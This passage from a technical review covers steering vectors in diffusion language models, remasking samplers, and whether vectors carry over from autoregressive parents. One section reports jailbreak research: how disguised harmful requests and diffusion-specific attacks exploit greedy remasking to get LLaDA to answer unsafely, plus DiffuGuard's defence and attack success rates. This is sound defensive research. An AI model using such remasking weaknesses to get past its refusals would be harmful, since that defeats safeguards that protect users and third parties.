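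Their experiments also show that order alone can change the content. They took prompts for which LLaDA assigned about equal probability to a male and a female protagonist, and had it write the story up to the first gendered word in either confidence order or random order. They then finished all the stories in the same random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories begun in confidence order and 49% of those begun in random order.

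Keeping more tokens per step strengthened the tendency. On such prompts, the male share under LLaDA's default rule rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. A steering strength chosen for slow generation may therefore have a different effect when the same model runs faster.

### Steering and token order in the same experiment

In the review-writing test described earlier, Aigueperse also changed the order in which LLaDA and Dream kept tokens. At each step, the method filled in a complete draft, deleted one new word at a time, and recorded how much the classifier's score for negative sentiment fell. It then ranked the positions by

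λ · confidence + (1 − λ) · contribution to the target

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary highest-confidence rule, and at λ = 0.5 confidence and contribution count equally. Both versions keep one token per step for 60 steps. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Steering | Confidence only (λ = 1) | Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | Gain from the new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
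| LLaDA | Difference in means | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dream | None | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Dream | Difference in means | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Choosing which guesses to keep thus changed sentiment more than the steering vectors did, although the vectors were not at their best strength. Random order did not have the same effect. On LLaDA without steering, sentiment reached only 0.41 with random order, and perplexity rose from 9.5 to 13.1, compared with 10.6 under the equal-weights rule.

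If steering worked mainly by getting negative words kept sooner, it should add less under a rule that already favours them. On LLaDA, steering added 0.15 under the confidence rule and 0.17 under the equal-weights rule, so the two effects were roughly additive. On Dream, it added 0.14 and 0.09 respectively. These figures show little sign of a strong interaction, but they cover only one strength per model, and the delay in the two-word example appears only when several strengths are compared.

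The result was different for the number of tokens kept per step, where steering roughly halved the benefit of adapting to the draft's score. Aigueperse let the sampler keep one to three tokens at a time, with more when the draft scored well, and compared this with a random schedule that took about as many steps. On LLaDA, the advantage over the random schedule was 0.14 without steering and 0.07 with difference-in-means steering. On Dream, it was 0.06 and 0.03. Steered drafts may score well at most steps, which would leave less to gain from choosing when to keep more tokens. On LLaDA, the adaptive schedule also gave higher perplexity than the random one.

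### When kept tokens can change again

In the samplers described so far, a token that is kept stays until the end. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, explain why this causes errors. If two neighbouring positions could hold either "They sell" or "She sells", a sampler that fills both at once can produce "She sell" and never repair it. Their sampler, ReMDM, remasks each kept token with a chosen probability at every step and fills extra masked positions to stay on schedule. It works with existing models without retraining.

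Suppose each token has a 0.05 probability of being remasked at each step, and steering stops early in the run. The chance that a token is never remasked over the next 20 steps is 0.95^20, or 36%. Over 60 steps it falls to 5%. The unsteered model resamples every token that is remasked, so steering may need to continue past the early steps for its effect to last.

This is also an idealisation. The network may predict the same word again, especially if the neighbouring words still carry the steered sentiment. ReMDM also has to lower the remasking probability near the end of denoising, because it can't remask more tokens than the number of masks due at the next step.

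One version of ReMDM remasks less confident tokens more often. It stores the probability p that each token had when the sampler kept it, and remasks tokens in proportion to e^(−p). A token kept at 0.50 is then about 1.5 times as likely to be remasked as one kept at 0.88. Strong steering raises the probability of the tokens it favors, so they would be somewhat less likely to be remasked, even after steering stopped.

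Newer models can replace tokens directly. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 16 billion and 100 billion parameters to correct wrong tokens as well as fill masks. The sampler uses two probability thresholds. It fills a mask when the top guess's probability exceeds the first, and replaces a kept token when a different token's probability exceeds the second. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes turning a doubtful token back into a mask instead.

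In the ferry example, suppose the replacement threshold is 0.7. Early steering makes the sampler keep "awful". Once the steering stops, the network's preference for "pleasant" returns to 0.73, so the sampler replaces "awful". With a threshold of 0.9, "awful" stays. Replacement also makes late steering more effective. At strength 3, late steering could replace a "pleasant" already in the text, which the original LLaDA sampler doesn't allow.

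An optional mode of LLaDA2.1 also revises earlier blocks, so even the opening words of a refusal can change. Bie and colleagues tested speed and accuracy but not steering. *ReMaRL* (2026) instead trains the remasking rule itself, using a small added network that takes the diffusion model's activations as input. A steering vector could therefore affect remasking directly, by changing that network's input, as well as through the predicted probabilities.

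### Rewriting a finished text

In *TimpaTeks*, Diandaru, Hanif and colleagues (2026) used repeated masking to steer existing text. With the base version of LLaDA, they tried to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, passages about cats into passages about dogs, and the reverse.

Their method first compares each token's activations with the steering vector, using cosine similarity, and masks the token with probability

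1 / (1 + e^(similarity/τ))

At τ = 0.5, a token with a similarity of −0.5 has a 73% chance of being masked, and one with a similarity of 0.5 has a 27% chance. LLaDA then refills the masks over several steps, adding the vector in every run and starting with its most confident guesses. The procedure can repeat for several rounds. Unlike ReMDM, which remasks tokens with a constant probability, this rule mostly remasks tokens that conflict with the target.

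More rounds changed the classifier's label on more texts, while perplexity stayed about the same or fell. In one review, "a fun, clever twist" became "a fun, horrible twist". Some edits were less successful, such as "hate able ogre" and a dog that "purred".

Three of the team's annotators compared 50 successful steering edits of each kind with texts that LLaDA produced from a prompt. For the reviews, they judged that steering preserved sentence structure better in 45 to 49 cases. For cats and dogs, they preferred prompting in 41 to 49 cases, because it often changed only the animal's name.

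These edits begin when the text is complete, at t = 0, so sentiment can still change at that point if the sampler reopens the right words. Late steering in ordinary LLaDA may therefore be weak partly because the sampler never reopens any. Diandaru and colleagues chose the strengths for their main tests by trial and error and always refilled the highest-confidence positions first. They did vary the number of refilling steps and the sampling temperature, and found that the method was not very sensitive to either.

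### Steering all positions or only the masked ones

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues added sparse autoencoder features at every one of 30 steps while Dream or LLaDA wrote 30 tokens. They steered all positions in Dream and only masked positions in LLaDA. They compared Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, using the same range of strengths. The table shows their steering score, which combines the gain in the concept with the change in perplexity:

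| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, features learned from visible tokens | Dream, features learned from masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream did better than Qwen at most layers, and its lead was by far the largest at the last layer. Little of that lead comes from perplexity, because the concept gain alone was 0.33 for Dream and 0.03 for Qwen. LLaDA also beat Llama 3 at layer 26, by 0.20 to 0.04.

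But the same strength produced different amounts of steering, since each position received the vector 30 times in Dream and normally only once in Qwen. In LLaDA, a position stops receiving the vector once it holds a word, so with one token filled per step, each position receives it between one and 30 times, or 15.5 on average. The higher scores may therefore reflect repeated opportunities to change the text rather than features that are easier to steer.

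Because the experiment steered the two diffusion models at different positions, it can't show which choice is better. The better choice may differ between the models. Che and colleagues note that Dream predicts each word from the output at the position before it. If that position already holds a word, steering only the masks in Dream's last layer would not affect the prediction. LLaDA predicts a word from the mask's own position, so steering the visible words in its last layer would not affect that prediction.

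Wang and colleagues also give an example in which Dream generated text in 10, 30 or 50 steps while a feature for limits and bounds was steered at the same strength. With 10 steps, the text mentioned a lower threshold, an upper cutoff and then both again, while with 50 steps it mentioned only one limit. This is only one example, but parallel generation could explain it. A model that fills three positions at once can add the steered concept at each of them, because none of the three predictions depends on the other two.

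The order of generation also affects how much the features change. In the mathematics test, Wang and colleagues compared the most active features at each position from one step to the next. These features changed little when the model filled positions in random order. With the largest-margin and lowest-entropy rules, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while those in deep layers kept changing even after a word was in place. A vector applied early might therefore be added to more varied activations under these rules. However, Dream solved only 8% of the problems in random order, so its steadier features may just reflect poor answers.

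### Greedy remasking and refusals

Remasking also affects whether a model refuses. *DiffuGuard* traces some of LLaDA's unsafe answers to its rule of keeping the highest-confidence tokens. When a user disguises a harmful request, words such as "sorry" and "Here" can both have high probabilities, at different positions. The sampler keeps the word with the higher probability, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

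To give the refusal a better chance, DiffuGuard ranks positions by

(1 − r) · confidence + r · random number between 0 and 1

The weight r starts at 0.3 for LLaDA and falls steadily to 0 at the last step. Suppose "Here" has a confidence of 0.88 and "sorry" has 0.73. The ordinary rule always ranks "Here" higher. With r = 0.3, "sorry" ranks higher 21% of the time, but this drops to 1% halfway through the run, when r = 0.15. A refusal vector that added one logit to "sorry" would raise its confidence to 0.88, the same as "Here", so randomness and steering can in principle partly substitute for each other.

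DiffuGuard also checks whether the prompt is an attack. It compares the average activations for the full prompt with those for the harmful request alone, which assumes that the defender can separate the two. If the activations differ too much, it remasks 90% of the first finished block and regenerates it over eight extra steps, barring the original words from the same positions. In the LLaDA tests, that block was the whole 128-token answer.

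Across four models and six kinds of attack, the whole defence reduced the average success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%. That figure includes a safety reminder added to the prompt. Without the reminder, DiffuGuard reached 27.8%. The results for LLaDA without the reminder show what each part contributes. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful requests, while PAD and DIJA are attacks designed for diffusion models:

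| Sampler or defence | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 24.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 74.7% |
| Random order | 20.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| DiffuGuard | 21.0% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 71.7% |
| Without added randomness | 24.0% | 63.1% | 51.9% | 74.5% |
| Without the check and rewrite | 21.0% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |

Changing the order made LLaDA only slightly safer, and nearly all the improvement on PAD and DIJA came from remasking the answer. Adding randomness by raising the starting value of r from 0.3 to 0.9 further lowered WildJailbreak's success rate, from 21.0% to 13.4%, but it also lowered the share of mathematics problems solved from 71.7% to 67.3%.

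## Do steering vectors from an autoregressive parent work in the diffusion model built from it?

With one exception, every text-model vector described so far came from the model it steered. Researchers have already measured many vectors for autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5, and Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. If those vectors still worked in Dream, researchers would not have to measure them again. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the evidence comes from unrelated models, comparisons between layers, and experiments that transfer weight changes instead of vectors.

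### Which models are related?

A steering vector can be added to any model with a residual stream of the same width, but the same entry may mean different things in different models. For example, swapping entries 7 and 12 throughout a network and reordering all its weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged, but a steering vector made for the original network now changes the wrong entries. There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to order their entries the same way.

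The original LLaDA was trained from random weights, so it has no autoregressive parent. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several diffusion models that do have one, including Dream and DiffuLLaMA, which started from LLaMA. *AR-MAP* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares the dimensions of parents and their diffusion models. Dream and its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, both have 28 layers and 3,584 entries per activation. SDAR-8B and its parent, Qwen3-8B, both have 36 layers and 4,096 entries. LLaDA's activations also have 4,096 entries, although it is unrelated to either model, so a shared width doesn't show that one model was made from another. Unlike the original LLaDA, LLaDA2.0-mini has an autoregressive parent, Ling-mini-2.0.

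### The test from LLaDA to Llama 3

The exception is the refusal direction that Shnaidman and colleagues found in LLaDA. Projecting it out of Llama 3 at every layer and position had no measurable effect. They conclude that the representations used for steering depend on the architecture.

But the two models also differ in their starting weights, training data and training objective. A null result is what we would expect by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, and projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/4096 of an activation's squared length. A vector moved between two unrelated autoregressive models of this width could fail for the same reason.

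The experiment also transferred the vector from a diffusion model to an autoregressive one, so it provides no evidence about whether a parent's vectors still work after conversion.

### What conversion could do to a vector

*Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical conversion, which copies the parent's weights, lets every position attend to every other and continues training on masked text. Each of these changes could affect a steering vector.

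Switching to bidirectional attention lets earlier tokens carry information about later ones. In an autoregressive model, the markers that come before the user's request cannot contain anything about it. Their activations are identical for harmful and harmless requests, so the difference in means there is zero. In LLaDA, however, Shnaidman and colleagues found a direction at these markers that worked almost as well as one taken after the request. Steering with it left 19% of answers rated safe, compared with 16% for the later direction. Conversion may spread information about the request in the same way, which would make a vector measured at the end of the parent's prompt useful at other positions too. Jiang and colleagues introduce bidirectional attention gradually, so that training can start from the parent's attention pattern.

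The masked objective adds a mask token, which the parent was not trained on, and the diffusion model has to learn to represent a missing word at that token's position. It may reuse the parent's directions, but the masked loss does not require it to.

The third change concerns which position predicts each word. In "The ferry leaves at six", an autoregressive model predicts "six" from the activation at "at". Dream keeps this one-position shift, so a late-layer direction that favours certain words can still favour them. If the model instead had to predict each word at its own mask, as LLaDA does, the late layers would need to hold the same information one position further right. This would matter for a vector added at one chosen position, but much less for one added at every position.

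Conversion may also preserve a direction only in part. Suppose the parent's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the best direction in the converted model. Adding it at strength α moves the activations by 0.5α along the best direction and by about 0.87α perpendicular to it, which may do harm. Doubling the strength gives the full α along the best direction but raises the perpendicular part to about 1.73α. The parent's vector would still change the text as intended, but with more damage to the writing.

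### Do Qwen2.5 and Dream have similar layers?

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much activations change direction from one layer to the next. In LLaDA, neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 through the first 13 layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and their profiles were very similar throughout the network.

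They then skipped the layers that changed activations least, never two in a row. The table shows how much of its original score on school mathematics each model kept:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

Dream depends on its individual layers much as Qwen2.5 does, and far more than LLaDA does. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of Dream's starting weights. But when four layers are skipped, the two versions of Dream differ more from each other than either differs from Qwen2.5.

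The layer profiles are weak evidence about whether steering vectors transfer, because each one compares activations only within a single model. Suppose the parent's activation is (1, 0) at one layer and (0.8, 0.6) at the next, a cosine similarity of 0.8. If conversion rotated all activations by 90 degrees, they would become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the similarity would still be 0.8. But the parent's vector (1, 0) would be at right angles to the corresponding direction in the new model, (0, 1). There is no obvious reason for conversion to rotate everything like this, but smaller changes in direction could also go undetected.

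On another measure, Dream looks more like LLaDA than like its parent, Qwen2.5. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. This normally makes predictions worse because the reconstruction loses information, but in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA it could make them better. The improvement was absent or much weaker in Qwen2.5. Dream's early-layer activations therefore seem to differ from Qwen2.5's in a way that the layer profiles do not show.

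Wang and colleagues also report that autoencoders trained on the base version of a diffusion model still work after instruction tuning. That is encouraging for reusing vectors, but *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that converting Qwen2.5 to Dream moved the weights 23 times as far as Dream's later instruction tuning did.

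### Keeping the parent's activations during conversion

Peng and colleagues tried to preserve the parent's directions. While converting Qwen3 models, they ran the frozen parent on the complete text and the new model on the masked text. An added loss, one minus the cosine similarity, kept the two models' activations close at every layer and position. They tested the converted models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed. After the same number of training steps, the added loss raised the share solved from 24.9% to 31.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for one with 1.7 billion.

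A model can therefore fill in masks while keeping its activations close to the parent's. This does not show that Dream keeps the parent's directions, since ordinary conversion has no loss that holds activations close to the parent's. The gains from adding that loss may even suggest that ordinary conversion moves the activations, because otherwise the loss would have had little to correct. But part of the gain may come from the parent seeing words that were hidden from the new model.

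The converted model's activations can be very similar to the parent's even when a steering direction has been lost. Suppose the parent represents positive text as (10, 1) and negative text as (10, −1), while the converted model represents both as (10, 0). The cosine similarity between the models is 0.995 for each kind of text, but the converted model no longer separates positive from negative. Subtracting the average activation before comparing the models would reveal the loss.

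Peng and colleagues trained a variant that is particularly promising for reusing vectors. They froze the word embeddings and the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and trained the rest, so the MLPs still write to the residual stream along exactly the same directions as in the parent. Freezing these parts made training up to twice as fast, and the HumanEval score rose slightly.

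### Moving weight changes instead of vectors

The strongest evidence that Dream has kept something of Qwen2.5's internal organization comes from its weights. Qin and colleagues subtracted the weights of base Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added 0.9 times the difference to base Dream without any further training. They also tried the reverse, adding the change from Dream's own instruction tuning to base Qwen2.5. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics:

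| Test | Dream, base | With Qwen2.5's change | Qwen2.5, base | With Dream's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 49.7% | 59.2% | 40.5% | 46.7% |
| IFBench | 14.0% | 25.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | 66.5% | 81.7% | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| MATH-500 | 20.8% | 40.2% | 17.4% | 16.2% |

On MATH-500, the borrowed change did slightly better than Dream's own instruction tuning, which scored 38.4%. The tests limit answer length, so some of the gain may come from shorter and better-formatted answers, but the change clearly still works after conversion.

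Most of the effect on MATH-500 came through the MLPs. In a separate set of runs, the score was 40.8% both with the full change and without its attention part, but 30.4% without its MLP part. This fits with Peng and colleagues' use of frozen MLPs. If conversion mainly changes how positions exchange information, a change to the parent's MLPs would still receive inputs much like those it was trained on.

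The reverse transfer improved instruction following but harmed mathematics. The same happened with another pair, Ministral-3-3B and the diffusion model made from it, where IFEval rose from 45.4% to 55.7% but MATH-500 fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a change learned after conversion may depend on features that the parent never had. If this also applies to steering vectors, transfer from diffusion to autoregressive models, as tested from LLaDA to Llama 3, would be harder than the opposite direction even for related models.

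A steering vector that works in one converted model might fail in another with the same parent, as happened with an instruction-tuning change. Qin and colleagues added the same change to Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder, which both started from Qwen2.5-Coder. On a stricter version of HumanEval, Dream-Coder improved from 57.9% to 67.1% with the change scaled by 0.6. DiffuCoder got worse at every scale they tried, falling from 61.6% to 60.4% at 0.1 and to 47.6% at 0.4.

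Large changes did not transfer. Qwen2.5-Math had much more training on mathematics than Qwen2.5, and adding the difference between the two models to Dream reduced its GSM8K score from 76.6% to zero. That difference was 82 times as large as a typical instruction-tuning change.

### Do borrowed changes need to be stronger?

Lin and colleagues also moved weight changes, but theirs came from training on pairs of better and worse answers. They often had to scale the changes to two to four times their original size in the diffusion model. On SDAR, the change from training for helpfulness raised the share of answers judged helpful from 31.3% to 52.2% at its original size, and to 72.8% at four times that size. The change from training on mathematics raised the GSM8K score only from 90.3% to 90.8% at twice its original size, and at three times that size the score fell to 60.4%.

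They argue that conversion changes the weights so much that a small preference change gets lost unless it is amplified. This explanation is doubtful. A weight change ΔW adds ΔWz to the output of a layer with input z, however far conversion has moved the weights. The effect of that addition changes only if z has changed or later layers respond to it differently. Qin and colleagues also did not need to amplify their instruction-tuning change, although the conversion to Dream had moved the weights about 32 times as far as that change. The original preference training may have been too weak. One could test this by amplifying the same change in the autoregressive parent and seeing whether the parent improves too.

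### Why weights and vectors can transfer differently

Because a weight change reacts to its input and a fixed vector does not, either one can survive a conversion that the other does not. An MLP computes

output = W_out · f(W_in · h)

where h is the activation, W_in determines what each neuron responds to, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W_out determines what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

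Suppose a neuron in the parent responds to equations with a strength of 2 and writes along (1, 0). Instruction tuning changes W_in so that the response doubles to 4. This shifts the parent's activations by (2, 0), so a steering vector computed from the shift points along (1, 0). Now suppose that conversion to a diffusion model has changed W_out so that the neuron writes along (0, 1), and later layers have adapted. Adding the parent's change in W_in to the diffusion model still doubles the response and shifts activations by (0, 2), which the later layers can use. The parent's steering vector still pushes along (1, 0), a direction the later layers no longer use for this neuron's output.

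The opposite can happen if the neuron still writes along (1, 0) but no longer responds to equations because conversion changed its input. Doubling a response of zero gives zero, so the weight change has no effect. Adding (2, 0) directly still works because it bypasses the neuron.

The success with Dream's weights is thus encouraging for steering vectors, but the vectors still need to be tested directly. Qin and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained Qwen2.5 and Dream on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. The two weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.009, but when added to Dream, they shifted its final-layer activations in much more similar directions than randomized changes did. Both shifts were in Dream, so the result does not show whether Qwen2.5's own activations shift in that direction. One could test this by adding the same weight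 change to both models and comparing the average activation shifts at each layer.

The weight experiments also show that autoregressive training can improve the order in which a diffusion model fills its answer. When Qin and colleagues combined the weight changes from instruction-tuning Qwen2.5 and Dream, the MATH-500 score was 45.0%, up from 38.4% for instruction-tuned Dream. Using only the combined model's word choices gave 42.8%, and using only its position choices gave 42.2%. A steering vector from the parent might also affect both the words and the order, even though the parent never chose which position to fill.

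### A direct test

The simplest test would add a sentiment vector from base Qwen2.5-7B to base Dream's activations. Refusal is a worse first choice because the two models learned to refuse separately, after Dream split off from its parent. If a refusal vector failed, it would be unclear whether conversion had changed the direction or Dream's later training had created a different one.

Both models would read the same positive and negative reviews, and the experimenters would compute a difference in means at the same layers in each. Layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 would be convenient, because Wang and colleagues have trained sparse autoencoders for both models there. The Qwen2.5 vector should first prove that it can steer Qwen2.5 itself. Dream would then write with each of these vectors, all scaled to the same length:

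| Vector added to Dream | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5's, from complete reviews | Tests whether the parent's direction still works |
| Dream's, from the same complete reviews | Shows what Dream's own direction achieves |
| Dream's, from reviews masked to the noise level being steered | Shows what measuring at the wrong noise level costs |
| Qwen2.5's, from two random halves of the reviews | Controls for ordinary variation between texts |
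| A random direction | Controls for the effect of any push of this size |

The fourth vector, the difference between two random halves of the reviews, is a stricter control than the fifth, which is a random direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that affect the model's output. The fourth vector is more likely to lie partly along them.

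Each vector would act in only one range of noise levels at a time, for example around t = 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Dream should fill one token per step, because in a run with four times as many steps as tokens, its features grew only late. The ranges should contain equal numbers of steps, so that the total steering strength is the same in each.

The experimenters should record the change in Dream's predictions at each step as well as the sentiment of the finished text. Qwen2.5's vector may fit best at t = 0.1, where inputs look most like the complete text Qwen2.5 learned from. But most of the words are already in place by then, so even a perfect vector could change the finished text very little. If the experimenters measured only the finished text, they could wrongly conclude that the direction had not carried over to Dream.

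Dream may also need smaller steering strengths than Qwen2.5. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into permanent weight edits, reports that steering Dream for safety worked only at strengths of 0.18 to 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 for autoregressive models. A strength borrowed from Qwen2.5 could ruin Dream's text and make a good vector appear to fail. The test should therefore cover many small strengths and compare the vectors at equal fluency.

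One could then calculate how much of the steering effect survives:

share recovered = (parent's vector − control) / (Dream's own vector − control)

Dream's own vector might raise the share of positive texts by 40 percentage points, the parent's vector by 21 and the control by 2. After subtracting the control, the parent's vector would then have 19/38, or half, of the effect of Dream's own vector. If the parent's vector failed at t = 0.9, Dream's own vector from complete reviews also failed there, and the one from masked reviews worked, the noise level would be a more likely cause of the failure than the conversion to a diffusion model.

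Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, the model made from Ministral-3, would help separate the causes further because it can generate text from left to right or by diffusion with the same weights. A vector could be measured in its left-to-right mode and added in its diffusion mode, where attention is bidirectional and some inputs are masked. If that vector worked while one from Ministral-3 failed, the weight changes made during conversion would be the likely reason.
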